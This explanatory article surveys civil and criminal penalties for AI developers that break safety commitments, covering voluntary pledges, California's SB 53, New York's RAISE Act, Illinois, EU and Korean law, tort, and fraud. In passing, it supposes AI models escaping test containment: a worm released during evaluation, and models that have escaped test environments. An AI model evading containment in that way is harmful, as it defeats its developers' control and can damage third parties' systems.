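# Civil and criminal penalties for AI developers that breach safety commitments

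## What is a safety commitment, and what can follow when a developer breaks it?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models publicly promise to test new models for dangerous abilities, protect their weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, watch for misuse, report serious incidents and, in some cases, withhold a model altogether. Any stated promise of this kind is a safety commitment. The developers are concerned about severe harms, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, and models that act outside their developers' control.

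For several years, a developer that broke such a promise risked little more than criticism. The European Union, California and New York have since passed laws that impose financial penalties for breaching some safety commitments, and further bills are pending as of December 2026. Whether penalties make developers keep their promises depends partly on how binding the promise was and partly on the kind of sanction that follows a breach.

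### Four kinds of commitment

Some commitments are voluntary pledges that companies make to a government or to the public, and they are not legally binding. The best-known example is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024 at the opening of an AI summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed at first, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute later counted 20 organisations. The signatories undertook to assess the risks of their models before deployment, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and publish a safety framework. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

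The text, archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also lets a signatory change its approach as the science develops, so long as it explains the change publicly. It sets no penalty and no procedure for deciding whether a company has complied. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments in the UK government announcement but added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

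The case of Google, one of the signatories, shows how hard it is to establish a breach. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that normally reports a model's abilities and safety tests. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) treated the omission as an apparent violation of the Seoul commitments and of an earlier set that Google had accepted at the White House in July 2023. In August 2025, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter from the campaign group PauseAI that accused the company of breaking its word. Google denied it. The signatories had undertaken to "publicly report" their models' capabilities, but the text sets no deadline, so a late report is arguably not a breach. No court or regulator was responsible for deciding whether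 it was.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a newer pledge and a looser one. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, the single page describes four layers of oversight:

- internal controls on models during training and deployment
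- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor
- an independent committee of the board

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. Nobody can enforce the agreement in court, although Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

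Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a writer whose team negotiated binding security agreements with companies for the US government, examines the pact's wording. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, which is hard to breach because it only states a belief. The word "will" appears only where they agree to meet regularly about standards. The companies have since made slightly more definite commitments. On 3 December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A company that misses either date will have broken a specific commitment, but it still won't owe anyone money.

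Many developers also publish a frontier AI framework, a document explaining how they will assess and limit catastrophic risks. A framework can be more precise than a pledge, because the company can name the tests it will run and the results that would stop a release. Suppose a developer's framework promises to test whether each major model can help with biological weapons before releasing it. A rival's launch is approaching, so the company releases a model and tests it a month later. The company has clearly breached its framework. But it wrote the framework and can amend it, and without a statute no official can punish the company just for breaking it.

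A duty set by statute binds a developer whether or not it agreed. A statute can also turn a developer's own commitments into legal duties. California's SB 53, for instance, requires a large frontier developer (a company above the law's size and computing thresholds) to publish a framework and then follow it. Under a law of that kind, if a developer runs a promised biological-weapons test late, the state can sue over a lapse that would otherwise be only an embarrassment. One awkward consequence is that a developer can lower its risk of a violation by promising less.

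An order is narrower still, because a regulator or court directs one named company to do something specific, such as withdraw a model or hand over test results. The European Commission can order a developer to take a general-purpose model off the EU market, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would create emergency orders. A developer that kept selling access to a model after the Commission ordered its withdrawal could hardly argue that the rule was vague or that it didn't know the rule applied. Disobeying a court order may also be contempt, which a judge can punish with fines and, for individuals, jail.

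### When a voluntary promise matters in court

Pledges and frameworks can have legal effect through tort law, the body of law on compensation for wrongs outside contract. In common-law countries such as the United States and Britain, everyone has a duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. Someone who fails in that duty is negligent, and the person harmed can sue. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that US courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. They often treat the violation of a protective statute as stronger evidence still, and sometimes as conclusive.

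*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force by this route. It relies on a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none at the time, but the owner had still breached the duty of care, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. The duty is to follow reasonable practice, even where common practice falls below it. An AI developer may therefore be unable to defend skipping a test by showing that its competitors skip it too.

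The argument is sound, but it only helps once somebody has been injured and sued. It is also largely untested. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on the liability of companies that build general-purpose frontier models, and they expected different US states to reach different answers. It is unclear how much weight a judge would give to a broken Seoul commitment.

### Three sanctions

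Damages are money that a court orders a wrongdoer to pay to the person harmed. They normally match the victim's loss, but a court can sometimes add punitive damages to punish and deter. A civil penalty is money that a company pays to the state for breaking a rule, without a criminal conviction. Criminal liability means that a company or person can be convicted of a crime, which can bring a fine, court supervision or, for individuals, imprisonment. In a typical American case, these consequences compare as follows.

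| | Damages | Civil penalty | Criminal liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who brings the case? | The person harmed | A regulator or attorney general | A public prosecutor |
| Who pays or faces punishment? | Usually the company | Usually the company | The company, individuals or both |
| Where does the money go? | To the victim | To the state | Fines go to the state; courts can also order repayment to victims |
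| Must anyone have suffered harm? | Yes | Usually not | Depends on the offence |
| Standard of proof | More likely than not | Usually more likely than not | Beyond reasonable doubt |

The standard of proof is how sure the court must be. "More likely than not" requires only a probability above 50%. "Beyond reasonable doubt" is much more demanding, though judges generally avoid putting a number on it. Many US states use a standard in between, "clear and convincing evidence", for punitive damages. Who imposes the penalty also varies. An American attorney general typically has to persuade a court to impose a civil penalty, while the European Commission can fine a developer itself, and the developer can then challenge the fine in court.

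One event can lead to all three sanctions. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a company whose researchers prompt a powerful model to write a computer worm while assessing it. The worm escapes the test environment through a weakness in the company's containment and damages millions of machines. The machines' owners could sue for damages. If the company had broken a statutory duty to follow its containment procedures, a regulator could seek a civil penalty for the same lapse. A prosecutor could bring charges if a criminal offence covered the conduct and the evidence met the higher criminal standard of proof.

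### What the developer knew or intended

Many rules also require proof of a state of mind, which lawyers call the mental element. Take a developer that released a model without a test that the law required. From the least to the most demanding, the prosecutor or plaintiff might have to show:

- **Strict liability:** the developer released the model without the test, and nobody need prove fault.
- **Negligence:** a reasonably careful developer would have noticed that the test was missing.
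- **Recklessness:** the developer was aware of a serious risk that nobody had run the test, and released the model anyway.
- **Knowledge:** the developer knew that nobody had run the test.
- **Wilfulness:** the developer skipped the test on purpose, usually knowing that this was unlawful.

Definitions differ between statutes, wilfulness most of all, and proving any of these about a large company is a problem in its own right.

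A developer's liability for harm depends partly on the mental element the law requires. Under a negligence rule, a company that took reasonable care owes nothing even if its model causes harm, whereas under strict liability it pays regardless. American courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI could conceivably be included. But judges are reluctant to extend strict liability, and they typically don't apply it to a dangerous object after its maker has sold it, so negligence is the safer assumption for now.

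It can be unclear whether a company knew about a problem, because it can choose not to find out. Some statutes therefore treat deliberate ignorance as actual knowledge. The False Claims Act, the main US civil law against defrauding the government, does this, as The Legal 500's *What Prosecutors Look For In A Customs Compliance Program* (2026) explains in the context of import duties. A similar rule in an AI safety law would apply to a developer that avoided running a test because it feared the result.

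### The company and its officers

A company is a legal person separate from the people who run it, so sanctioning one doesn't automatically sanction the other. When a developer pays damages or a penalty, the business and ultimately its shareholders bear the cost. The executive who approved the release may lose a bonus or nothing at all.

A company can commit a crime only through people, and legal systems differ on when to hold it liable for what they do. American federal courts generally hold a company liable for an employee's crime if the employee acted within the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Britain has also created offences of failing to prevent certain crimes, including bribery and fraud. Bracewell's *Compliance* (2026), a law firm's guide to the British rules, notes that an effective compliance programme can be a complete defence to these offences. That defence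 gives companies a reason to build internal controls before anything goes wrong. The offences concern financial crimes and don't cover AI models, but legislators could draft a safety offence along the same lines.

To punish an officer, a prosecutor usually has to show what that individual did or knew. According to The Legal 500, US Justice Department guidance treats the lack of an effective compliance programme as one of the circumstances in which executives are most likely to be personally liable.

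### Why "civil" covers two different things

Civil liability includes both damages and civil penalties, though people often speak of it as a single, milder alternative to prosecution. A developer can face a civil penalty for a breach that harmed nobody, whereas damages follow harm.

If a technician in the earlier example had happened to unplug the test machine before the worm escaped, the company would have been just as careless, but nobody could claim damages because nobody would have lost anything. If a statute required proper containment, though, the regulator's case for a civil penalty would be as strong as it was when the worm damaged millions of machines.

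This matters a great deal for commitments meant to prevent rare disasters. If skipping a particular test led to catastrophe once in a thousand releases, developers could skip it hundreds of times without harming anyone, and each uneventful release would make the test look more like a waste of money. Developers would owe no damages until the disaster happened.

Tort claims might not achieve much. A plaintiff has to trace the injury back through the model's behaviour to something the developer did, which can be very difficult if several companies and a malicious user stand in between. Judges sometimes limit liability for enormous losses because they consider it unfair or socially undesirable. A company may also be judgment-proof, meaning that its assets and insurance can't cover the full sanction. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that tort law cannot give a company a proper financial reason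 to avoid harms so large that the damages would exceed its value. Losses can also exceed the available funds in the nuclear industry, where, as Kierans and colleagues note, US law caps liability for reactor accidents at the maximum insurance available to the industry.

Civil penalties avoid these difficulties because the state can impose them early, for the skipped test itself. Damages are still useful because a lawsuit can reach careless conduct that no legislator thought to prohibit. The prospect of a lawsuit also adds to the cost of breaking a rule, which van der Merwe and colleagues consider especially useful where regulators struggle to check compliance. Injured people also have a strong motive to look for evidence, but when a breach hurts nobody, a regulator or someone inside the company has to notice it.

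## What penalties do the AI safety laws now set?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI models. Each law sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation of the main rules. The European Union can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which could mean hundreds of millions of euros for the largest companies. None of these laws makes it a crime for a developer to break a safety commitment. California came closest in 2024, when an early version of a bill would have applied perjury law to developers' safety certificates, but legislators removed that provision before the final vote.

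### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest duties apply to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

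The penalty clause is short. As reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, it makes a large frontier developer liable if the company does any of the following:

- fails to publish a required document or send it to the state
- makes a prohibited false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its own compliance
- fails to report a critical safety incident
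- fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and the amount depends on the violation's severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, in civil court. An injured member of the public can't, and neither can the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports. The clause doesn't define how to count violations. If a developer skipped the same promised test on three models, the Attorney General could argue that it committed three violations, while the developer could argue that it committed only one.

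Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A start-up with revenue of $400 million could hide a serious incident and owe no penalty under that clause. While the bill was pending, trade associations criticised the revenue threshold, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that small firms can build influential and potentially risky models.

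### How a promise becomes a legal duty

The last item on the list matters most for safety commitments, because it lets the state enforce a developer's own framework. *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists ten subjects the framework must cover. They include the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards tied to those thresholds, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. But the state lets the developer choose the thresholds, tests and safeguards.

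In the earlier example of the late biological-weapons test, the Attorney General would need to show that the company was a large frontier developer, that its framework promised to run the test before release, and that it released the model first. The quality of the test wouldn't affect the case. If the company had also announced that it was following its framework, that statement could be a separate violation, unless it was reasonable and made in good faith.

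A developer can reduce this risk fairly easily by changing the promise. SB 53 allows a company to amend its framework if it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Read literally, this might let a developer drop a test, release the model the next day and publish the change several weeks later, though it would still have to defend the decision in public.

A developer can also word its commitments vaguely. A promise to take "appropriate" precautions is harder to check, and harder to break, than a promise to run a named test before every release. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's earlier *SB 53* (2025) describes a July 2025 draft of the bill that addressed this problem. Independent auditors would have checked developers' compliance every year from 2030 and listed any passages too unclear for them to tell whether the developer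 had complied. Legislators dropped the audits before passing the bill.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That version is much closer to California's law than the bill New York's legislature first passed, and it uses California's computing and revenue thresholds.

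The amended text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* lets the Attorney General sue a large frontier developer over the same four kinds of failure as in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act doesn't give private citizens a right to sue over a violation, but it preserves duties under other laws, so someone injured by a model could still bring an ordinary negligence claim.

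California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. If New York enforces the requirement for detail, developers will have to make more specific promises, and the Attorney General will find it easier to show in court that they broke one.

New York also gives some enforcement power to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which will keep a register of large frontier developers. These companies may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that identifies their owners, offices and contacts. If a company fails to file or doesn't correct false information, the office can, after notice and a hearing, impose a penalty of $1,000 a day. A full year of noncompliance would cost $365,000, a small sum for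 a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

The office's other powers may matter more. It can write rules to implement the Act and consider additional reporting requirements, and developers pay its running costs. California's legislators considered letting their Attorney General update the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but removed that power before SB 53 passed.

### Illinois and mandatory audits

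Illinois followed in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. A summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), gives the same maximum penalties as New York's law, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in New York, only the Attorney General can sue. The Daily Herald reported that lawmakers added an amendment to make clear that private citizens can't bring a case under the Act.

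Illinois's disclosure statement requirement and whistleblower protections begin on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties don't begin until 1 January 2028, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Throughout 2027, a developer that ignores its own framework will therefore risk a penalty in California and New York but not in Illinois.

The annual audit is new in American law. A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor to assess whether it has substantially complied with the Act, and must give the auditor unredacted versions of its published documents. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must describe any material deviation from the law and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then publishes a summary of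 the auditor's report and sends a redacted copy to the Attorney General.

Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists failure to obtain the audit among the violations that can lead to a penalty. This gives Illinois an advantage over the other two states, because the Attorney General can easily establish whether a company missed an audit and may learn of other breaches from audits that do take place.

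The three laws can also apply to the same lapse. From 2028, a developer that skipped a promised test on a model available nationwide could in principle owe $1 million under each law, or $3 million altogether, for a first violation. A repeat violation could cost up to $7 million altogether, because the maximum rises in the other two states but stays at $1 million in California. Each state's Attorney General would have to bring and win a separate case.

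### Outside assessment in California

California added two laws on outside assessment in September 2026. AB 1405 covers AI auditors, and SB 813 covers independent verification organisations, the private bodies that a government licenses to assess a developer's safety practices.

SB 813 attracted attention because its first draft, in 2025, would have given a developer with a certified model a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. Such a defence could encourage companies to seek an assessment, but it would also leave some victims without compensation if the assessor made a mistake. Without an express statutory defence, a developer can still offer a favourable assessment as evidence that it took reasonable care, but the court doesn't have to treat that evidence as conclusive.

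A defence against injury claims wouldn't protect a developer from civil penalties. SB 53's penalty clause has no exception for companies that have passed an outside assessment, so a developer that passed one could still owe the state a penalty for skipping a test it had promised in its framework.

### The European Union and South Korea

Article 101 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for a provider with a turnover below €500 million, and €600 million for one with a turnover of €20 billion.

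Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider for infringing the Act's rules on general-purpose models, withholding information or supplying misleading information, refusing access for an evaluation, or failing to carry out a measure it has requested. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Before imposing a fine, it must give the provider its preliminary findings and a chance to respond. If the provider appeals, the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

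The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply regardless of what a developer has promised. Many developers have also signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply, and the European Commission must take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

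South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is far milder. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. Developers of very large models must identify and reduce risks. If a company fails to do so, the science ministry can order it to correct the problem, and a fine follows only if it disobeys. A leading AI company would probably worry more about the order than the fine. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

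The laws compare as follows.

| Law | Who can face a penalty | Maximum | Who imposes it | Start | Crime to break a safety commitment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | $1 million per violation | A court, if the Attorney General sues | 1 January 2026 | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for disclosure failures | A court, if the Attorney General sues; the new office for daily penalties | 1 January 2027 | No |
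| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | A court, if the Attorney General sues | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Providers of general-purpose AI models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | 2 August 2026 | No |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI businesses | 30 million won | Science ministry | 22 January 2026, with a grace period | No |

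### Why California dropped perjury

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, in 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Its early versions would have created a state body called the Frontier Model Division and required developers to certify to it, under penalty of perjury, that they had met the bill's safety requirements.

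Under the provision, an executive who signed a certificate that the company had run a required test, knowing that it hadn't, could have been prosecuted for perjury, which carries up to four years in prison in California. The provision would not have made unsafe development itself a crime. If a company skipped a required test and admitted it, the state could have sought only a civil penalty.

Opponents concentrated on that risk. Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, and a group of founders argued that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. Wiener correctly answered that perjury requires a deliberate lie, so an honest mistake about a model wouldn't count. The founders' worry is still understandable, because the early bill called for developers to certify predictions about what a new model could do. An engineer whose prediction failed might have had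 to convince an investigator that the mistake was honest.

In August 2024 legislators replaced the bill's perjury provision with civil penalties for false statements. Wiener's office said that the change left no criminal penalties in the bill and that opponents had misrepresented the original provision. Legislators seem to have made the change more to get the bill passed than because they thought prison wouldn't deter anyone.

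Under the remaining civil penalties, a developer whose violation caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have owed up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model with $100 million in computing costs, the limits would have been $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also have sought punitive damages and court orders.

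The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defended the bill's requirements as "not onerous", partly because developers claimed to be doing similar risk assessments already.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them, and that it was not based on evidence about how AI systems were developing. He accepted strong sanctions in principle, writing that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable".

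### How SB 53's maximum fell to $1 million

Wiener's next bill was SB 53, which relied on civil penalties. In early July 2025 its text still left the amounts blank, with a higher figure to come for wilful or reckless violations. The Assembly committee then proposed amendments that linked the penalty to what the developer knew and how much danger it created:

- **Up to $10,000** for an unknowing violation that created no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. A first offender would have had 30 days to correct the problem and pay nothing.
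- **Up to $100,000** for a violation that was either knowing or dangerous, but not both.
- **Up to $1 million** for a violation that was both knowing and dangerous, and up to $10 million for any repetition.

By September, a single maximum of $1 million had replaced all of these. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described this as a cut from $10 million and listed it among changes made to address opponents' concerns. It also called the result "much more lenient" than SB 1047.

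That is true for the worst offenders, but the $10 million maximum had applied only to repeated violations that were both knowing and dangerous. The maximum for a first violation of that kind stayed at $1 million. For a harmless and unknowing violation, such as publishing a report late by mistake, the maximum rose from $10,000 to $1 million, and the developer no longer had 30 days to correct it. A court must still consider severity and would be unlikely to impose a penalty close to the maximum for a late document. But the final law is much less specific about how a developer's penalty would change if it broke a promise knowingly or repeatedly.

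Three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, objected to the new version. In a joint letter, they called a $1 million fine excessive for what could be a paperwork error. They asked for at least 60 days to correct violations and wanted the state to focus on material failures. Their complaint about paperwork was reasonable, though they overlooked that $1 million is the maximum.

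Anthropic supported the bill even though it would have to comply. The company argued that competition could otherwise push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes as models became more powerful. A law that held every large developer to its published framework, with monetary penalties for breaking it, would let companies compete without that pressure. This is a good argument for an enforceable rule, but it gives no reason to think $1 million would be enough to make companies follow it.

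California's compromise has since influenced the other states. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The 2026 amendment cut both by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that this brought the penalties closer to those in SB 53. Illinois then adopted New York's reduced figures.

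## When is a broken safety promise already deception or fraud?

A developer that breaks a safety promise can face a penalty even if no AI statute covers the promise, because older laws prohibit companies from misleading customers, investors and federal officials. These laws punish false or misleading statements rather than the broken promise itself, so liability depends largely on what the developer said, whom it told and what it intended at the time.

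Suppose a developer announces on its website in January that it won't release its next model until it has tested whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. In June it releases the model without running the test. The legal position depends on which of these things happened:

- The managers intended to run the test but dropped it in May to beat a rival's launch.
- The managers had already decided in January to skip the test.
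- The launch announcement in June said that the model had passed the test.

A claim that the model passed the test is a false statement of fact. A promise concerns the future, so it can't be false in quite the same way. But anyone who makes a promise implies that they intend to keep it, so managers who had already decided to skip the test when they promised in January misstated their intentions. If they changed their minds in May, they didn't lie in January, and breaking the promise generally isn't fraud.

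In 2016 this distinction led a federal appeals court to throw out a penalty of about $1.27 billion against the mortgage lender Countrywide and its parent, Bank of America. The government had shown that Countrywide knowingly sold worse loans than its contracts promised, but not that the company meant to break the contracts when it made them. In the AI example, a prosecutor would want evidence of that intent, such as a January project schedule that left no time for the test.

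The main American laws, compared below, all generally require the statement to be material, which means roughly that it could influence the recipient's decision.

| Law | Civil or criminal? | Must the developer have meant to mislead? | Must anyone have relied on the statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | Civil | No | No |
| State consumer law | Mainly civil | Usually not | Usually not, if the state sues |
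| Securities fraud | Either | Usually at least recklessness; wilfulness for a crime | Yes if an investor sues; no if the government does |
| Wire fraud | Criminal | Yes | No, but the scheme must aim at money or property |
| False statements to federal officials (18 U.S.C. 1001) | Criminal | The speaker must have known that the statement was false | No |

### Misleading customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, it must show that a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material to them. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a customer lost money.

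Section 5 is therefore the easiest law to use against the managers who changed their minds. If the January promise was still on the website when the model came out in June, a customer could reasonably have assumed that the model had been through the test. The company would have no defence to that misleading impression merely because it was honest when it made the promise.

Materiality would be harder to prove. The FTC presumes that an express claim matters to customers, but a company can try to prove otherwise. Someone who pays for a chatbot to help with emails probably doesn't choose it because of a biological-weapons test. The agency would have a better case if a business had asked about safety testing before signing a contract.

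Vague statements are also difficult to challenge. OpenAI has called keeping communities safe a "top priority", according to KLCC's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). Courts often treat such language as a general boast that no reasonable person would rely on. A promise to run a named test before release, however, is specific enough to be misleading.

The FTC ordinarily can't collect a civil penalty for a first deceptive statement under section 5. It must first obtain an order against the company, and later breaches of that order can bring penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. These orders commonly last 20 years and can require specific safeguards, so a developer that broke a voluntary promise could become legally bound to keep it.

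Most states have similar consumer laws, and many let the attorney general seek penalties immediately. California's Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so 400 violations would match the $1 million maximum in SB 53. If a court counted each misled customer as a separate violation, a company that misled a million customers in the state could face up to $2.5 billion. Judges have wide discretion over the amount and would be unlikely to impose a penalty close to that.

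Private plaintiffs usually have a harder task because they must show that the deception affected them. Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, an opinion piece by a campaigner for AI regulation in Hawaii, accuses OpenAI of abandoning key safety commitments. Even if that is true, someone who did not buy anything in reliance on a commitment has little to claim under consumer law when the company drops it.

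### Misleading investors

Securities fraud is a material misstatement made in connection with the purchase or sale of securities, such as shares. A private investor who sues must generally prove that the company knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, that the investor relied on it, and that it caused a loss. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, can sue without showing reliance or loss. The Justice Department can prosecute wilful violations, for which individuals face up to 20 years in prison.

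These rules also cover private share sales, so they already apply to developers that have never listed on a stock exchange. In the example, a developer that told investors in June that its model had passed the test, while raising money from them, would face serious legal risk. Investors could plausibly regard the test as material even if most customers didn't, since a disaster or a government ban could destroy much of the company's value.

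A developer that changed its mind and said nothing would be in a stronger position. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that silence alone doesn't violate the SEC's main anti-fraud rule. An omission violates the rule only if it makes one of the company's statements misleading. An investor would have to argue that some later statement, perhaps a general description of the company's safety process, was a half-truth because it didn't mention that the test hadn't been done.

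A public share offering increases a developer's legal exposure. The company must file a registration statement with the SEC, including the prospectus given to investors. If the statement contains a material falsehood or leaves out a material fact that it needed to include, buyers can sue the company without proving intent to deceive. They usually don't have to prove that they read the statement either. Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can also be liable unless they show that they took reasonable care to check the facts.

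Suppose the developer's prospectus falsely stated that it tested every major model for biological risks before release. The developer sold 100 million shares at $100, and the price fell to $70 when investors learned the truth. The buyers could claim up to $30 a share, or $3 billion in total, but the developer could reduce that sum by proving that something else caused part of the fall.

A prospectus also has to describe the risks to the business, and a developer can mislead investors by presenting a problem that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against Google's parent company, Alphabet, over a privacy flaw in its social network. Investors alleged that the company had warned such problems might happen when it already knew about one. The same reasoning could apply to a developer that warned its models "could" escape from a test environment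 after several had done so.

Promises about future testing also get less protection in an initial public offering. Federal law gives listed companies a partial defence for forecasts and plans that come with proper warnings, but the defence doesn't cover initial public offerings. OpenAI is preparing for a public listing, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*, so its lawyers will presumably have to decide which of its safety statements they can defend.

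### Lying for money, or to federal officials

Wire fraud is a scheme to obtain money or property through material falsehoods, using an interstate electronic communication such as an email or a website. It carries up to 20 years in prison. The prosecutor must prove an intent to defraud, which would normally rule out convicting the managers who changed their minds in May.

The managers who never intended to run the test would be at risk if they made the promise to win business. Suppose a bank refused to buy access to the model unless the developer promised to test it first, and the developer made that promise with no intention of keeping it. The bank's fees would be the money the scheme obtained. It might not matter that the model worked well. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the fraud convictions of a contractor and its manager who had won painting contracts with a false promise about their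 suppliers, even though the customer got the work it paid for.

A lie told only to improve the company's reputation, or to discourage legislators from regulating it, would be much harder to prosecute as wire fraud. The Supreme Court has repeatedly held that the scheme must aim to obtain money or property, and a favourable political climate does not count as either.

Section 1001 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement in a matter within federal jurisdiction. The maximum penalty is five years in prison. The speaker doesn't have to be under oath or seeking money, and the official who receives the statement doesn't have to believe it.

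A developer would therefore risk prosecution if it falsely told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates frontier models, that it had completed the biological-weapons test. The January post on the company's website would probably fall outside the section because it was addressed to the public. Most broken pledges would probably fall outside it too. The executives who signed the White House accord, for example, only stated a belief about what companies should do, and a prosecutor would have to prove that they didn't believe it.

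Both offences require knowledge, but deliberate ignorance can sometimes count as knowledge, as it does under the False Claims Act. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, calls this wilful blindness.

### When the developer rewrites the promise first

The question is harder when a company openly changes its policy before doing what the old policy prohibited. Anthropic did this with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a frontier AI framework first published in 2023. The company had pledged to pause training or delay deployment if its models' abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant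 lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's main reason for replacing the pledge was that pausing development alone might make the world less safe. If a careful developer paused while others continued, less careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would find it harder to do useful safety research. The company also pointed out that governments had been slow to regulate, and that a single developer might be unable to implement some of the strongest safeguards alone. It replaced the pledge with safety roadmaps and reports on its models' risks.

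Critics can reasonably argue that Anthropic should have kept its original pledge because competition was exactly the pressure it was supposed to withstand. To show fraud, however, a prosecutor would need evidence that the company didn't mean the pledge when it made it. The record does little to help, since the pledge stayed in the policy for more than two years and Anthropic publicly announced and explained its replacement.

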